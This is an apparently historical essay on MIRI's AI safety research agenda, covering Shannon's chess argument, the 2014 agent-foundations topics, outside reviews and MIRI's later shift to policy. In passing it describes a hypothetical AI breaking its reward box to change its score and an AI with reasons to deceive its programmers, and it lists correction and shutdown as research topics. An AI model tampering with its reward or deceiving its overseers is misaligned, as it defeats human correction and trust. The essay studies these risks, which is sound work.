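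Their main example was chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it. In a calculation each step follows necessarily from the one before, he wrote, but no move in chess has to follow from the last. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a machine could play perfectly:

1. List every legal move, every reply to each of them and so on, until every line ends in a win, a loss or a draw.
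2. Work backwards from the endings. A position is a win for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. It is a loss if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. Otherwise it is a draw.
3. On reaching the present position, choose a move that leads to the best result.

No computer will ever run this program from the start of a game. Shannon estimated that there are about 1,000 ways to play each pair of moves and about 40 pairs in a typical game, which gives 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰, possible games. A computer that checked a billion billion games a second would need 10¹⁰² seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

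The program is still useful as an idea. Deep Blue, which beat the human world champion 46 years later by MIRI's count, looked a limited number of moves ahead and then estimated how good each position was. Shannon's program defines what is being estimated, which is the result of a full search. An engineer who judges positions by counting pieces can then look for cases where the count is a bad guess at that result, such as when a player is a queen ahead but about to be checkmated.

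Chess supports the claim that a program nobody could run can help people design one that works. It gives less support to the claim that such a program makes the working one trustworthy. Nobody could use Shannon's program to certify Deep Blue's moves, and Deep Blue's builders found out how well it played by having it play. Chess also has an exact definition of winning. MIRI was looking for something similar for AI, and the chess example doesn't show that anyone will find it.

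*MIRI's Approach* showed what was missing with a second example, a computer the size of Jupiter whose only goal is to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. People knew roughly how to program a computer with unlimited power to get a high score from a box that sets questions and marks the answers, essentially by using a version of AIXI. But the box would have to be indestructible, or the program would probably break it open and change the score.

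Diamond has no such score. The computer would have to look inside its own model of the world, find the carbon atoms and count the ones bonded in the right way. It would also have to keep recognising diamond after it discovered that atoms are made of smaller particles. Nobody could write this program, even for a computer of unlimited size. MIRI thought most AI researchers were working on problems that people could already solve in principle, and it wanted to work on problems that nobody could yet solve even in principle.

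The distinction is useful, and it explains why MIRI didn't expect ordinary progress in AI to solve its problems. But assuming an unlimited computer also removes difficulties that may matter a great deal in practice. A real AI learns from limited data and takes shortcuts, which cause some of its faults. A theory of agents that never need shortcuts won't describe these faults.

Soares and Fallenstein argued for theory by citing a 2002 case in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a simple evolutionary program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio and picked up a signal from nearby computers. Tests on a simulated board would have missed this, because nobody would have thought to simulate radio waves. The case shows that tests can mislead, but Bird and Layzell discovered the trick by building the circuit,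 not through a theory of oscillators.

### The agenda of December 2014

By the end of 2014, MIRI's list had grown well beyond decision theory and the Löbian obstacle. MIRI published a supporting paper on each of six topics:

- how an AI can model a world that it is part of
- decision theory
- reasoning about mathematical facts that it hasn't had time to work out
- reasoning about successors more intelligent than itself
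- accepting correction and shutdown
- learning what people value.

The last two topics were close to what Yudkowsky and Steinhardt had discussed at the October meeting, and the first was the problem that Steinhardt had wanted to solve before the shutdown button. The first four were all part of the challenge of building an agent that reliably pursues its goals. Soares and Fallenstein explained that this challenge had produced the most questions that people could work on, so MIRI still chose its problems largely for their tractability.

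In their discussion of values, Soares and Fallenstein proposed a way to avoid mistakes like the one in Yudkowsky's example of an AI that pursued smiles instead of happiness. If every happy figure in an AI's training data is a living person, the data can't show whether being alive matters. They wanted an AI that would notice such gaps and ask its operators about them.

They also explained why people shouldn't leave these problems to future AI systems, as Karnofsky had suggested. An AI has reasons to improve its vision or language skills, so people can safely delegate that research. But if an AI has a reason to deceive its programmers, they can't trust it to design an AI that won't deceive them. This is a strong argument for studying early how to correct an AI and shut it down. It is a weaker argument for studying decision theory early, because people could check an AI's suggestions about decision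 theory more easily than its motives.

MIRI conceded in its agenda that an AI could probably become more intelligent than people while using the causal reasoning that MIRI considered faulty. MIRI meant its decision theory to make such an AI reliable, and did not think the theory was needed to build one.

In a short subsection on whether the research might be irrelevant, Soares and Fallenstein wrote that any work done in advance carries that risk. They saw the choice as starting now or trying to produce all the theory at the last minute. This leaves out Steinhardt's option of starting now on something else. They partly addressed that option elsewhere, explaining that they had left out subjects such as program verification because many people already worked on them.

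### What outside reviewers thought

In 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $500,000 to MIRI despite "strong reservations" about its research. Open Philanthropy had found the work especially hard to evaluate, so it had arranged reviews of five papers or results from 2015 and 2016 that MIRI considered among its best. All five came from the 2014 agenda, which MIRI had by then renamed "agent foundations".

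Open Philanthropy's technical advisers thought that this agenda had limited potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research. According to a summary of the grant decision on Pablo Stafforini's website, they also agreed that the work was unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within the next 20 years. Open Philanthropy made the grant anyway, partly because of MIRI's early explanation of why AI systems need the right values and the chance that its research would improve.

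That October, MIRI (2016) answered questions on the internet, and one of its staff listed evidence for and against its work:

| In MIRI's favour | Against it |
|---|---|
| An outside reviewer called its proof-checking result an important milestone. | Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted that decision theory, reasoning about successors or reasoning about unproved mathematics would matter for safety. |
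| Scott Aaronson considered logical induction important. | The reviewers found the earlier results that led to logical induction unimpressive. |
| A leading AI conference accepted one of its papers on agents that reason about each other. | No leading decision theorist had publicly endorsed its decision theory in any significant way. |

Most of the favourable evidence is about the quality of the mathematics, but the advisers mainly doubted that it was useful, and better theorems would not have removed that doubt. The reviewers also seem to have underrated work that soon led to MIRI's best result, which suggests that even the quality of early papers in a new subject is hard to judge.

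MIRI (2016) called the reviewers' criticisms generally reasonable and said it had expected most of them. Its staff found it harder to explain why they and the advisers disagreed. One staff member attributed part of the disagreement to different mathematical intuitions that neither side could state precisely. The staff member and Christiano disagreed about how hard it would be to make an AI safe without a proper theory of how it reasons. If that is very hard, MIRI's problems are worth solving whatever the first AGI looks like, but most of the case for choosing them disappears if people can make an AI safe without such a theory.

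Soares was encouraged by the progress. A year earlier he had named five big open problems and said he would be thrilled to see serious progress on any of them within five years. He thought logical induction had already made serious progress on two of them, and perhaps three.

MIRI's grants grew despite the doubts. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended another $3.75 million over three years, though it noted that in 2016 it had been unconvinced of the value of MIRI's approach compared with others.

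The advisers expected MIRI's theory to be least useful if advanced AI came from deep learning. Ten years into their 20-year period, the most capable AI systems are all trained neural networks.

### MIRI changes direction

MIRI had begun to take that path seriously by 2016. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) set out eight areas of research on systems that learn, and about half of MIRI's researchers started work on them. Two of the paper's main questions were how to specify the right objective and how to prevent harm when the objective is slightly wrong. Both were closer than the Löbian obstacle to what Steinhardt had recommended.

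In 2017 MIRI moved most of its effort to a new programme that involved much more engineering. Soares announced in December 2020 that this programme had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. His assessment did not cover the work on decision theory or Löb's theorem, which MIRI continued to support on a smaller scale.

The larger change came in 2023, when MIRI decided to put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained the decision in a post the following year. MIRI thought it very unlikely that researchers would learn to make AI safe before somebody built an AI more intelligent than people, and it had been surprised by how seriously politicians and the public took the danger after the release of ChatGPT. Its main aim was now an international agreement to stop progress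 towards AI more intelligent than people.

In its 2014 agenda, MIRI argued for starting on the theory early so that it would be ready when needed. By 2023, MIRI expected that people would need the theory before it was ready. Bourgon described the whole field's progress, including MIRI's, as small compared with what was needed, but he did not write that the theory had been irrelevant.

The new priorities also reversed the decision of 2013, when Muehlhauser was content to leave outreach to other groups. They were somewhat closer to what Dai had asked for, but he had wanted more people to study strategy in the open, whereas MIRI had already decided what it wanted governments to do. One staff member added a dissenting note to Bourgon's post, arguing that MIRI was still better suited to research in the longer run and should do more experiments.
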